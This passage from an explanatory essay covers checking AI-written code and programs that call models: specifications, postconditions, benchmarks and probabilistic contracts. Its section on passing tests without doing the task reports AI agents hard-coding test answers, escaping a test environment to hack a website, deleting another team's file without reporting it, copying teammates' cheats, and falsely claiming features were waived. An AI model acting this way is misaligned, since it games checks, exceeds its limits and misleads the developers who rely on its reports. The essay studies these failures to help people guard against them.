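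She proposes recording this information in what she calls credentials. Each entry has an attribute, a value, a level of credibility and a source, and entries can contradict each other. For the invoice reader, they might look like this:

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct amounts | At least 99.5% | 95% confidence needed | Requirement |
| Correct amounts | 99.2% | High | Test on last year's invoices |
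| Correct amounts | Often wrong on foreign invoices | Medium | Accounts clerk |

Shaw leaves open how developers should combine such evidence and choose the most cost-effective ways to get more. The entries above don't justify letting the reader pay every invoice, but the company might let it pay small invoices from familiar British suppliers and send the rest to the clerk.

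## Can a developer's intent be turned into checks?

The rules for the invoice reader could catch some wrong amounts but rarely show that an amount was right, so the company still needed its clerk. Checks can establish more when the model's output is a program. A developer can run the program on thousands of inputs before relying on it, and sometimes prove that it meets a specification on every input.

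The developer first has to say what the program should do. Suppose someone asks a model for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. As Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out, for the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A typical model writes code for the first meaning, and that code runs without errors whichever one the developer had in mind. A short postcondition separates the two:

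```
assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in result)
assert all(n in result for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
```

The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. The second requires the result to include all such numbers. The answer [1, 2, 3, 4] fails the first line because the original list contains 2 twice. A developer who wanted [1, 3, 4] would therefore discover the error the first time the check ran on a list with a repeated number.

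Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for automatically translating informal intent into checkable specifications, and argues that it matters more for reliability than better code generation does. AI now produces code faster than people can review it, and some developers accept it without reading it. A specification is often much shorter than the code, and a computer can check the code against it.

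### From one test to a full specification

Specifications for code range from a single example to a complete description:

| Form | In the duplicates example | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] must give [1, 3, 4] | Running the program on that list |
| Code contract | The two assertions above | Running the program on any list |
| Logical contract | The same conditions, written in a language such as Dafny | A verifier, which tries to prove them for every list |
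| Domain-specific language | A full description in a specialised notation | A compiler that generates code provably matching the description |

Domain-specific languages work well for narrow tasks that come up often. For example, 3DGen uses AI agents to translate the prose documents that define internet protocols into a language called 3D. A verified compiler then turns each 3D description into a parser, the code that reads incoming data. According to Lahiri, 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard network formats. The compiler's proof covers the step from 3D to the parser but can't cover the translation from prose to 3D, so 3DGen generates tests to check that translation.

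Developers can also get more out of an ordinary contract by checking it on random inputs, which is called property-based testing. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how developers can reduce a model's guesswork, recommends this because if the developer and the model both forget an edge case, neither will write a test for it. A random generator may produce an empty list or a huge number that neither considered.

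Moving towards complete specifications takes more work. The essay warns that for a messy real-world application, a full formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the program. This can happen even with tiny programs. The two assertions above don't say what order the numbers should be in, and one way to complete them is to replace them with this:

```
assert result == [n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]
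```

If the right-hand side of a specification is already a working version of the function, the developer has specified the program by writing it. Other tasks are easier to specify. For example, checking that one number divides another is much easier than finding a number's factors. Lahiri suggests starting with a few tests where a model is most likely to misinterpret the request, and writing stronger specifications only where the software needs them.

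### Checking the specification

A specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. It needs both properties, because a postcondition that is always true is sound but rejects nothing, and one that is always false is complete but accepts nothing.

Prasetya and colleagues give an example of an unsound postcondition for findMax. Suppose a model adds the condition that the result must be at least zero. The postcondition then rejects −2, the correct answer for the list [−5, −2, −10]. A developer would probably notice this quickly, because a correct program would trigger an alarm. An incomplete specification lets bugs through without an alarm, so nothing alerts the developer to the problem.

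Both properties can be estimated from tests before anyone has written the program. A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts the expected output in each of them. To measure completeness, a tool changes the expected outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. For the two assertions about duplicates, the test could be that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4], with five alterations:

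| Altered output | Do the assertions reject it? |
|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | Yes, because 2 occurs twice in the original |
| [1, 3] | Yes, because 4 is missing |
| [ ] | Yes, because all three numbers are missing |
| [4, 3, 1] | No |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | No |

The assertions reject three of the five altered outputs, so they score 60%. The last output is surely a mistake, since it adds a duplicate. But [4, 3, 1] is wrong only if the developer cares about the order. Otherwise it is correct, and a specification that rejected it would be unsound. The score therefore depends on knowing which alterations are errors. It also depends on the alterations resembling mistakes that people and models make, which Lahiri considers one of the hard parts.

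Experts can miss incomplete specifications. In one published set of specifications, GPT-4 had written one in Dafny for a method that returns the common elements of two lists. It had two conditions:

- if x is in the result, then x is in both lists
- the result contains no repeats

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the right answer, [2, 3], but it also accepts [2] and the empty list, which has no elements that could break either condition. A method that always returned an empty list would therefore satisfy it for every pair of lists. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first condition fixes this by requiring every common element to be in the result. Automated testing found this gap, along with several other labelling and copying errors that people had missed.

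*The Specification Spectrum* contains a similar gap. Its example property for a sorting function is that each item in the result must be no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list also satisfies this property, so testing it on thousands of random inputs would not expose the error. One ordinary test, such as checking that [1, 3, 2] gives [1, 2, 3], would catch it. More inputs cannot make up for a missing condition, which is a good reason to keep a few plain examples even when there is a general rule.

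Preconditions complicate the definitions. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, give a version that includes them. Let D be the set of valid inputs and f(x) the intended result for x. For a contract with precondition Pre and postcondition Post:

- It is sound if, whenever Pre(x) is true, x is in D and Post(x, f(x)) is true.
- It is complete if, for every program P that gives a wrong result somewhere in D, there is an input x for which Pre(x) is true and Post(x, P(x)) is false.

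Researchers can't test a contract against every faulty program, so they use a sample, known as mutants. Many are made by changing one line of a correct program. A contract "kills" a mutant if it detects the mutant's incorrect behavior.

### Asking the user about examples

A mutant shows that a specification allows some behaviour, but not whether the developer objects to it. Lahiri writes that the user is the only oracle for the correctness of a specification. The practical problem is how to consult users without asking them to read logical formulas, which even experts misjudge.

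TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, asks about concrete examples. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer describes a function, and a model writes several candidate programs and tests.
2. The system looks for inputs on which the candidates give different results, since these are probably where the request is ambiguous.
3. It shows the developer a test for such an input, and the developer answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
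4. It discards candidates that conflict with the answer, and can then ask about another test.

For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", one proposed test is that [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the developer rejects the test, the system drops the candidate programs that keep repeats. The developer has then decided how to handle repeats, which they may not have thought of, and can keep approved tests to check later versions of the code.

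In a controlled study, 15 professional developers correctly judged AI-generated code for benchmark problems 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% with it. They also reported less mental effort with the tool, and most preferred using it. The difference in accuracy is large enough to be convincing despite the small sample. It is less clear how well the method would work on larger projects. Benchmark problems are small and have predetermined right answers. In a real project, the person answering "yes" or "no" may have to decide what is right on the spot, and generating enough different candidates for a large program takes a lot of computation.

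### How good are the postconditions that models write?

Models can draft specifications as well as code. In a 2024 study that Lahiri describes, models wrote postconditions for functions in large Java projects with hundreds of known bugs. The postconditions caught only about one in eight of the bugs, but these were real bugs and the models are now very old. The bugs caught included some that Daikon, a well-known older tool, had missed. Daikon infers rules from a program's behavior as it runs, so it can easily turn a bug into a rule.

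Prasetya and colleagues tested 24 models, also mostly old by now, on 40 small tasks. Each model had ten attempts per task to write a full postcondition from an English description. The best models solved most tasks, but no model solved all of them. One task was to return the string with the longest "stutter", defined as a run of the same letter. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 wrote postconditions that passed 93% of the tests but counted "11" as a stutter, even though 1 is not a letter. The researchers admit a human programmer might miss this too.

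The hand-written tests used to judge the postconditions were also too weak, even though they ran every branch of the reference programs, which is usually considered thorough. When the researchers added automatically generated tests, 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 postconditions that had passed turned out to be wrong.

Functions in real projects are harder. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) collected 420 Python and Java functions from 121 open-source projects, with about 24 mutants for each. It counted a set of postconditions as sound if it held throughout the project's tests, and as complete if it was sound and every mutant violated it. The table gives the average over three conditions, in which the models were given the code, the comments or both.

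| Model | Sound, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Complete, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 26% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 4% | 6% |

Completeness is a strict measure, because a set of postconditions that kills all but one of the mutants counts as incomplete. But when Zhang and Zhai examined 50 cases in which a sound set missed a mutant, 78% of the gaps were in how the postconditions constrained the return value. Many checked only its type, a rough range or a special case. A developer who saw such a check pass would learn very little about whether the function computed the right result.

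In a sample of 50 unsound postconditions, 54% misused the specification language, for example by referring to the earlier value of a variable that had not existed earlier. Another 34% required behaviour that neither the code nor the documentation supported. Adding a short grammar guide to the prompt raised Claude's soundness from 63% to 81%, but its completeness only from 21% to 28%. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes in the specification language, but it is harder to guess how much better they are at completeness. Completeness also fell as functions got longer. When Claude saw only the code, it wrote complete postconditions for 39% of functions under 20 lines and 8% of those with at least 40.

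Richter and Wehrheim show why the precondition matters. One of their tasks is a function that returns the largest prime factor of n, where n is greater than 1 and not prime. An earlier method asked a model only for a postcondition, and the model wrote that the result must be prime and divide n. This is incomplete, since for 12 it accepts 2 as well as 3. Without a precondition, a verifier also raised a false alarm by reporting a bug for n = 1, an input the function was never supposed to handle.

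False alarms like this were very common. On 164 small Python problems, 87% of the postconditions GPT-5 wrote with the earlier method passed the tests, but only 13% survived CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that violate a specification. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for a full contract, with preconditions as well, 89% passed the tests and 81% survived CrossHair. The tests had missed the problem because they contained only valid inputs.

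Surviving CrossHair means that the tool found no violation in 60 seconds, which is weaker than a proof. Only about 30% of GPT-5's full contracts were both sound and strong enough for CrossHair to catch every mutant. A developer could reasonably use contracts like these to look for bugs, but passing them doesn't show that a program is correct.

### Ten programs built from their manuals

A manual is a much better starting point than a one-line prompt. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten Linux utilities in C. The utilities included grep (which searches text), less (which displays long files) and make (which builds software from source code). The agents worked from the published manuals and were not allowed to look at or run the original programs, although the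 original code may have been in the model's training data.

The agents followed a more careful process than most commercial projects do. They turned each manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, and then wrote a design. Where the manual was ambiguous or left something out, they asked a person and suggested answers. They wrote the code one feature at a time until all the tests passed. Separate agents audited the result against the manual and looked for security bugs.

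The program `make` passed all of its agent-written tests and more than 20 audits, but it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL and SQLite. Fixing the problems they found took about another week. Another program, `less`, recognised 11 command-line options but did nothing with them. Four audits missed this, as did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed.

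Some of the tests were too weak in the same way as the postconditions above. They checked that the program accepted an option, but not that the option changed anything. The agents also never implemented incremental scrolling in `less`, even though the design correctly said that several options needed it. Agents sometimes claimed that somebody had waived a feature when nobody had. Shafique and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an agent's progress reports as hypotheses.

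The audits could be wrong in the other direction too. One called for grep to reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual defines a negative limit as no limit. An agent made the change, and the next audit rechecked the manual and reversed it.

The manuals did not resolve every disagreement. They were sometimes inconsistent, and some tests from the original projects required behaviour that no manual mentioned. In those cases, a person could run the original program and decide which behaviour to follow. Developers of new software would have to decide without an original to run.

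The researchers tested the finished programs with random and mutated input, a method called fuzzing, and found them typically as reliable as the human-written versions and often more so. The AI-written programs had fewer memory errors but hung more often. Fuzzing mainly detects crashes and hangs, so a version of make that read its input and stopped without doing anything would pass. These results therefore don't show that the programs did what the manuals said.

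### When the code and the check share a misreading

Using a model to write the specification saves work, but the specification can then repeat the model's misreading of the request. Suppose the model takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number. It writes code that does this, a test that expects [1, 2, 3, 4], and a postcondition that requires the result to have no repeats and to contain exactly the numbers in the original list. The code passes the test, and a verifier could even prove that it meets the postcondition for every possible list. If the developer wanted [1, 3, 4], the proof is valid but the function is still wrong, and the requirement gap is as wide as before.

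A proof that code satisfies its postcondition is useful because the developer then has to check only the postcondition, not the code. Someone still has to check that the postcondition matches the developer's intent, and the proof may make things worse if it leads the developer to skip that check.

A specification that a model writes after reading the code is even less independent. Prasetya and colleagues note that specifications taken from code can inherit its bugs. If a faulty findMax returns the minimum, a model might write that the result is less than or equal to every element. But the code is also very helpful for writing detailed postconditions. Zhang and Zhai found the widest gap between soundness and completeness when models saw only the comments, and suggest that the code supplies most of the information needed for completeness. Reading the code therefore makes it easier to write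 a thorough check of what the program does. Such a check is useful for catching accidental changes later, but it doesn't help much in finding out whether the program ever did what the developer wanted.

Having a second model write the specification helps if that model interprets the request differently from the first. But models learn from similar data, so most would probably choose the more common meaning of "remove duplicates". TiCoder has a related weakness because it looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree. If every candidate keeps one copy of each number, no disagreement prompts it to ask about the other meaning.

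The best protection is evidence that is independent of the model's reading of the request, such as an example the developer worked out by hand before seeing the code, or a job the finished program has to do. The tests for make came from the same manual as the code, so the agents who wrote both could overlook the same things. Building the Linux kernel tests every feature of make that the build relies on, including any that no agent had put on a checklist.

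### Passing the tests without doing the task

So far the model has been trying to write the right program. An agent can also pass the tests by exploiting them. Suppose the only test for removing duplicates is the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. This function passes:

```
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    if numbers == [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]:
        return [1, 3, 4]
    return numbers
```

An agent that writes code, runs the tests and revises until they pass is searching for any program the tests accept. It can find one by doing the task properly, but recognising the test inputs or editing the tests may be quicker. If developers train a model by rewarding it for passing tests, they reinforce whatever made the tests pass, including these shortcuts. Taking such shortcuts is usually called reward hacking, a form of specification gaming. Checking the postcondition on random lists would expose the function above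 almost immediately, provided the agent could not change the postcondition.

The shortcut can also be outside the code. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

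The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes cheating as interfering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or overstepping a limit the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

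These are the rates for some of the 20 models. Those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's report on the results.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are big enough to matter when choosing a model, but the rates don't measure how often AI-written code passes its tests and misses the developer's intent. Some of the cheating, like the deleted file, has nothing to do with tests. And an agent that misreads "remove duplicates", or writes a weak test for a feature it believes it has finished, is not cheating under this definition, so even a model that never cheated could have produced the first version of make.

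Cheating rates also depend heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A developer who runs several agents on a project should therefore probably remove rejected cheats from the shared record, rather than just mark them as failures.

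It can be hard to tell cheating from a misunderstanding. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess in a test of "your ability". A chess engine was available, and Astra used it in all 20 runs. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When the prompt linked to a definition that required the decisions to come from the model's own thinking, Astra did not use the engine in any of five runs.

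This suggests that a better specification can prevent some apparent cheating. But there were only five runs, and the definition nearly forbade the engine outright. Astra also never mentioned the engine in its final answers in the original 20 runs, which is harder to explain as an honest misreading.

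## How much of classical program semantics still applies when a step is a model call?

When a model writes a program, the code stays fixed afterwards, so a developer can test it at length or try to prove it correct. A program that calls a model while it runs gets a new reply each time, so any proof about it has to cover replies nobody has seen. Classical theory can handle this, because programmers have long had to reason about steps whose results they can't predict.

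### The weakest precondition of a model call

The weakest precondition of a command C for a postcondition Q, written wp(C, Q), is the least demanding condition that guarantees C will finish with Q true. For an ordinary assignment, we can derive it from the code. If the command is x := x − 5 and Q is x > 10, the weakest precondition is x > 15.

Nondeterministic commands can produce any of several results, and the program text doesn't determine which. For these commands, Dijkstra required the postcondition Q to hold after every possible result. If a command can subtract either 5 or 8 from x, the weakest precondition for x > 10 is x > 18, because x must still exceed 10 if the command subtracts 8.

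A model call can be treated the same way. Weng and colleagues write a call as M(π(x)), where x is the program's state, π is the prompt template that turns it into a request, and M is the model. As before, let V be the set of outputs that the interface accepts, and assume for now that a complete reply arrives and the provider enforces the schema by constrained decoding. The caller can't rule out any member of V, so:

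wp(r := M(π(x)), Q) = "Q(x, v) is true for every v in V"

In the help-desk program, V contains three labels. If Q is "r is one of the three labels", it is true for every v in V, so the weakest precondition is "true" and the program can make the call in any state. If Q is "r is the right label for this email" and the email is about a broken login, Q is false for "billing", which is also in V. The weakest precondition is then "false", meaning that nothing the program does before the call, such as cleaning up or translating the email, can guarantee Q.

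The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula. A careful prompt makes good replies much more likely, but it contributes no more to a proof than an empty prompt does.

The formula also limits which postconditions a developer can prove. Suppose a developer has proved {P} r := M(π(x)) {Q}. Then Q(x, v) must be true for every x that satisfies P and every v in V, so Q follows from P and the fact that r is in V. If the program then runs a check C(x, r) and the reply passes, the developer can also rely on C(x, r). Every provable postcondition therefore follows from what was true before the call, what the decoder enforces, and what later checks establish.

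Weng and colleagues classify the constraints on a call in a way that fits this result. A prompt-only constraint appears only in the request, so it adds nothing provable. A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug. A capability-bound constraint can't fail, because the program gives the model no means of breaking it. For example, a model can't delete a file if the program gives it no tool for deleting files.

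A caller usually has no proof that any particular reply is impossible, so it is reasonable to treat a model as a device that can return anything, even though real models are much better than that. Other researchers have made similar assumptions. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), for example, treats the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to replies. A proof then has to work for every such function, which is no easier than proving the same thing for a device that can return anything. The only extra fact the proof can use is that identical requests get identical replies, and the paper suggests storing past replies where a program needs this to be true.

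### A call, a check and a fallback

A check can rescue a proof that the bare call would ruin. Here is a simple version of the invoice reader, where `order_value` comes from the company's own purchasing records:

```
amount = read_invoice(invoice)     # model call
if amount is not None and 0 < amount <= order_value:
    pay(amount)
else:
    send_to_clerk(invoice)
```

The value None covers refusals, time-outs and replies that stop halfway. Let Q be "either the company has paid a positive amount no larger than the order value, or it has paid nothing and the clerk has the invoice". For an if-statement with condition C and branches A and B, the rule is:

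wp(if C then A else B, Q) = (if C is true, wp(A, Q)) and (if C is false, wp(B, Q))

The proof has to cover every value of `amount`, but the condition splits these values between the two branches:

| Point in the program | What is proved there | Why |
|---|---|---|
| After the call | `amount` is a number or None | The schema, and the code that handles failed calls |
| Before `pay` | 0 < `amount` ≤ `order_value` | The check passed |
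| After `pay` | The company has paid that amount | The contract of `pay` |
| Before `send_to_clerk` | The company has paid nothing | No earlier line makes a payment |
| After `send_to_clerk` | The clerk has the invoice, and the company has still paid nothing | The contract of `send_to_clerk` |

Q is therefore true on both paths, whatever the model returns. The second path works because it doesn't use `amount`. If the fallback had passed the rejected amount to another function, that function would have needed to accept any number.

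The proof depends on where `order_value` comes from. If a second model call had read it from the invoice, the check would only compare one unproven number with another.

Q is also much weaker than what the company wants. In the deposit example, the company owes £900 on a £1,200 order, but an amount of £1,200 passes the check, so the company overpays even though the proof still holds. A program that sent every invoice to the clerk would also satisfy Q, so the proof doesn't show that the model saves anyone any work.

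For some tasks, a check can establish everything the developer wants. Suppose a program asks a model for a factor of a large number n, and accepts r only if 1 < r < n and r divides n exactly. Any answer that passes is a factor, even if the model guessed it. No such check exists for whether the help-desk label is right.

### Contracts that hold most of the time

Under a probabilistic contract, if P is true before the call, Q will be true afterwards with probability at least 1 − d, where d is the allowed failure rate. If the help-desk model labels 98% of emails correctly, d might be 0.02. A theory that only allows "always" and "not guaranteed" leaves out this success rate, which is the most useful fact about the model.

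The probability of a correct reply can describe repeated replies to one email or replies to all the emails the program receives. In the first case, a perfectly repeatable model is right either 0% or 100% of the time. Developers usually measure the second. Like any accuracy target, a 98% rate across all emails can hide a rare type of email that the model always gets wrong.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a formal language for programs that hold conversations with models. Its theory assigns a probability to every possible reply to a conversation, and assumes that the real model's replies follow those probabilities. The language's interpreter runs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean can check what follows from the assumption, but not whether it is true of a particular model.

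*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a contract for a whole session of an AI agent, with three parameters, p, δ and k. With probability at least p, the agent must obey every hard rule at every step. It may break soft rules temporarily, but if the share of them it obeys falls below 1 − δ, it must recover within k steps, again with probability at least p. For an agent that handles refunds, "never refund more than the customer paid" would be a hard rule and "stay polite" a soft one.

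A guarantee about a whole session is much harder to meet than the same guarantee about a single step. An agent that obeys a strict rule in 98% of its steps may break it at least once in a large share of its sessions.

### Twenty steps at 98%

With classical contracts, if C₁ guarantees R, and C₂ guarantees Q whenever R is true, then running C₁ and then C₂ guarantees Q. With probabilistic contracts, each step adds some risk that Q will not hold.

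Suppose a program makes 20 model calls in a row and each meets its contract in 98% of runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The 98% figures alone do not imply independence, however. Without that assumption, a developer can use the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one failure is no larger than the sum of the separate chances. Here the sum is 20 × 0.02 = 0.40, so all 20 steps succeed in at least 60% of runs. Both this floor and the best possible result can occur:

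| How the failures overlap | Runs in which all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Each step fails on a different 2% of runs | 60% |
| Failures are independent | 67% |
| All steps fail on the same 2% of runs | 98% |

The last case is plausible. If all 20 steps handle the same invoice and the model can't read German, every step may fail on a German invoice but succeed on a British one.

The guaranteed floor on the chance that every step succeeds falls quickly as steps become less reliable. For 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the chance would be about 36% if the steps were independent, but the guaranteed floor is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the floor is zero whenever the average success rate of m steps is at most 1 − 1/m, which is 75% for four steps.

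Multiplying the steps' success rates can also give the exact success rate of the whole chain when the steps aren't independent, provided the 98% for each step is measured in runs where all the earlier steps succeeded. But developers often test each step separately on inputs they have prepared, so the figure for step 12 describes how it handles tidy test inputs rather than whatever step 11 produces.

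The simplest way to estimate a chain's success rate is to run the whole chain many times. If that isn't possible, Bhardwaj and colleagues measure how often groups of steps succeed on the same tasks and compute the lowest overall rate consistent with those measurements. For one four-step system, data on individual steps and pairs guaranteed a success rate of at least 25%. Adding data on groups of three raised this lower bound to 41%. Data on individual steps and pairs can't determine the overall rate, because two three-step systems can match on all of these measurements but succeed overall 39% and 33% of the time.

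### From probable to provable

*AI for software engineering* (Meyer, 2025) applies Dijkstra's version of this arithmetic to AI-written code. If each of 1,000 modules has a 99.9% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, the whole system has only about a 37% chance of being correct. With 5,000 modules, the chance is less than 1%. Meyer argues that current AI gives the most likely answer instead of deducing the right one, so even very good models can't produce reliable large systems unless something else guarantees that the parts are correct.

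Meyer wants AI programming to move from "probably" correct to "provably" correct by having AI propose both code and formal specifications, and having a verifier prove that they match. Apart from possible faults in the theory or tools, a module proved correct has a probability of effectively 1 of meeting its specification, so adding more such modules doesn't lower the probability that all of them meet their specifications.

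The 37% chance that all 1,000 modules are correct assumes that their errors are independent, as Meyer notes. Without that assumption, the union bound guarantees nothing, because 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the chance could be as high as 99.9% if the errors always occurred together. On average, the system would contain one faulty module, and whether that makes it useless depends on what the module does. Meyer holds that professional software either works or is useless, but he accepts that demos and other casual programs can tolerate quite a few errors. The arithmetic is therefore a strong argument against calling unverified software guaranteed, but a weaker argument against using it.

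Meyer also acknowledges that developers almost never get the specification and the code right on the first attempt, and that proof tools are still hard to use.

The argument carries over only partly to programs that call a model at run time. A faulty module is no longer a risk once someone repairs it, but a model call carries a new risk on each run. Developers can prove conditions that a check can decide, such as the limit on the invoice payment, but they cannot use a verifier to raise the probability that the label fits the email from 98% to 100%.

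### When checks and shared mistakes change the sum

Even an imperfect check can help a lot in a long chain. Suppose again that 20 independent steps are each right 98% of the time. After each step, a check catches nine out of ten wrong replies and never rejects a right one. A person then corrects whatever it catches. Each step now has an uncaught error only 0.2% of the time:

| Result of a run | Without checks | With checks |
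|---|---|---|
| Every reply is right | 67% | 67% |
| Some replies are wrong, but a person corrects them all | 0% | 29% |
| At least one wrong reply gets through | 33% | 4% |

The guaranteed minimum share of runs with no uncaught error also rises, from 60% to 96%. This follows from the union bound, so it doesn't require the steps to be independent. However, a person has to step in on nearly a third of runs. The calculation would need more terms if the check also rejected some good replies, or if the program handled failures by asking the model again.

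It also assumes that the check catches nine out of ten errors. This is plausible for a check written in code against reliable data, but riskier to assume of a second model. Suppose the first model is wrong 2% of the time and the second misses 2% of those errors. Only 0.04% of replies would then contain an uncaught error. If the second model instead misses nine out of ten errors because it makes the same mistakes, 1.8% get through, which is 45 times as many and almost as many as with no check.

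Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often this kind of overlap occurs in 18,000 tasks where one agent handed its work to another and fixed code scored both. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. By comparison, two independent agents that each failed 39% of the time, about the rate the researchers report for one group of agents, would fail together on about 24% of such tasks.

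Some of the overlap may have come from the second agent working from the first one's mistakes. But giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the association, so the shared model was probably part of the cause. Choosing a model from a different company did not reduce it significantly further. The experiment used small models on tasks they often failed, so the 90% figure may not apply to a strong model that rarely makes mistakes.

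Other research suggests that better models do not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models made more similar errors. On one set of questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar errors. Neither paper covers the models of late 2026, but a developer who uses one model to check another should measure how often they fail together before multiplying their error rates.

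When model calls share mistakes, a developer who assumes their failures are independent will tend to underestimate how often a chain succeeds and overestimate how much protection a second model gives. If every step in a chain must succeed, failures that fall on the same runs ruin fewer runs in total. But a second model meant to catch the first one's errors is less useful when it makes the same mistakes.

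### A check that was right about the old draft

So far the program has acted on each reply immediately. Many agents instead keep old replies in their context, the messages that the program sends to the model with each request, and use them later. A reply that was correct when it arrived may no longer justify an action the agent takes later.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives the example of an agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records the message "result = passed". Oma then edits a required field. The message is still in the context and still true of the earlier draft, but it is not evidence that the new draft is ready.

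Ordinary programs have this problem too. A variable called `ready` can remain true after the draft has changed. A proof in Hoare's system would normally expose the mistake, because an assertion about the draft can't be assumed to hold after a command changes the draft. The agent's case is harder because Oma changes the draft outside the program, and the old result is text that may not identify the draft it describes.

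Alglave and Cousot separate what a message claims from what a program may do with it. They judge a claim against three collections of facts and rules:

- accepted domain knowledge, such as the current passport rules and the true state of the application
- knowledge extracted from sources, such as official web pages, scans and form fields, which may be wrong or out of date
- the messages in the current context and whatever the system derives from them

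Each collection may justify a claim, justify its opposite, do both, or do neither. A claim is reliable if a message asserts it, the context supports the message, the sources support that particular claim, accepted domain knowledge justifies it, and none of the three collections also justifies the opposite. The sources must support the particular claim because stored data can lack the detail needed to justify it. For example, if the app stores a clear passport scan and a blurred one as the same thumbnail, the thumbnail alone can't show that the passport number is readable.

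Justified reliance adds conditions for acting. The evidence that the action needs must be current, meaning that no later event has invalidated it. The necessary people must have given permission, and the rules must allow the change that the action makes. Alglave and Cousot work through several cases, including these:

| Proposed step | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the original draft as ready | Accept | The checks and Oma's confirmation are current |
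| The model reports that the original draft is ready | Accept | The sources and rules support the claim |
| From the same context, the model reports that a later draft is ready | Reject | No source or rule supports the claim |
| After the edit, mark the new draft as ready using the old checks | Reject | The edit has made the form check out of date |

The second and third rows have the same input. Alglave and Cousot treat a model as able to return any output in a set, as in the weakest-precondition formula, and apply the checks separately to the one it returns.

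### What a guard can and can't distinguish

The table assumes that the program has a record of the edit. But if Oma changes the form just before the agent marks it as ready, and nothing records the change, the program has exactly the same information as if she had left the form alone.

A guard is code that decides whether to allow an action. Alglave and Cousot prove that a guard can accept all the acceptable actions and no others only if situations it can't distinguish always require the same decision. Here the action is fine if Oma left the form alone and wrong if she edited it, but the guard can't tell which happened, so to be safe it has to reject the action in both cases. More computation on the same information would not help, but a service that reports which draft is current would.

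The most permissive safe guard accepts an action only if the action would be acceptable in every situation that matches the available information. This has the same form as the weakest precondition of a model call, which requires the postcondition Q to be true for every possible reply.

The theorem also explains why the invoice check let the £1,200 payment through. If one £1,200 order has a £300 deposit and another has none, and the model returns £1,200 for both, the check receives the same two numbers each time, although only one payment is right. Tightening the limit can't separate the two cases, so the check needs another source of information, such as the company's record of past payments.

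Choosing which information to collect can be difficult in a large system. Alglave and Cousot prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of services is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but a developer can still use a larger set than necessary.

The framework needs a great deal of input from the developer. Someone has to supply:

- the domain knowledge, or reliable upper and lower limits on it
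- what each message means and which claims it asserts
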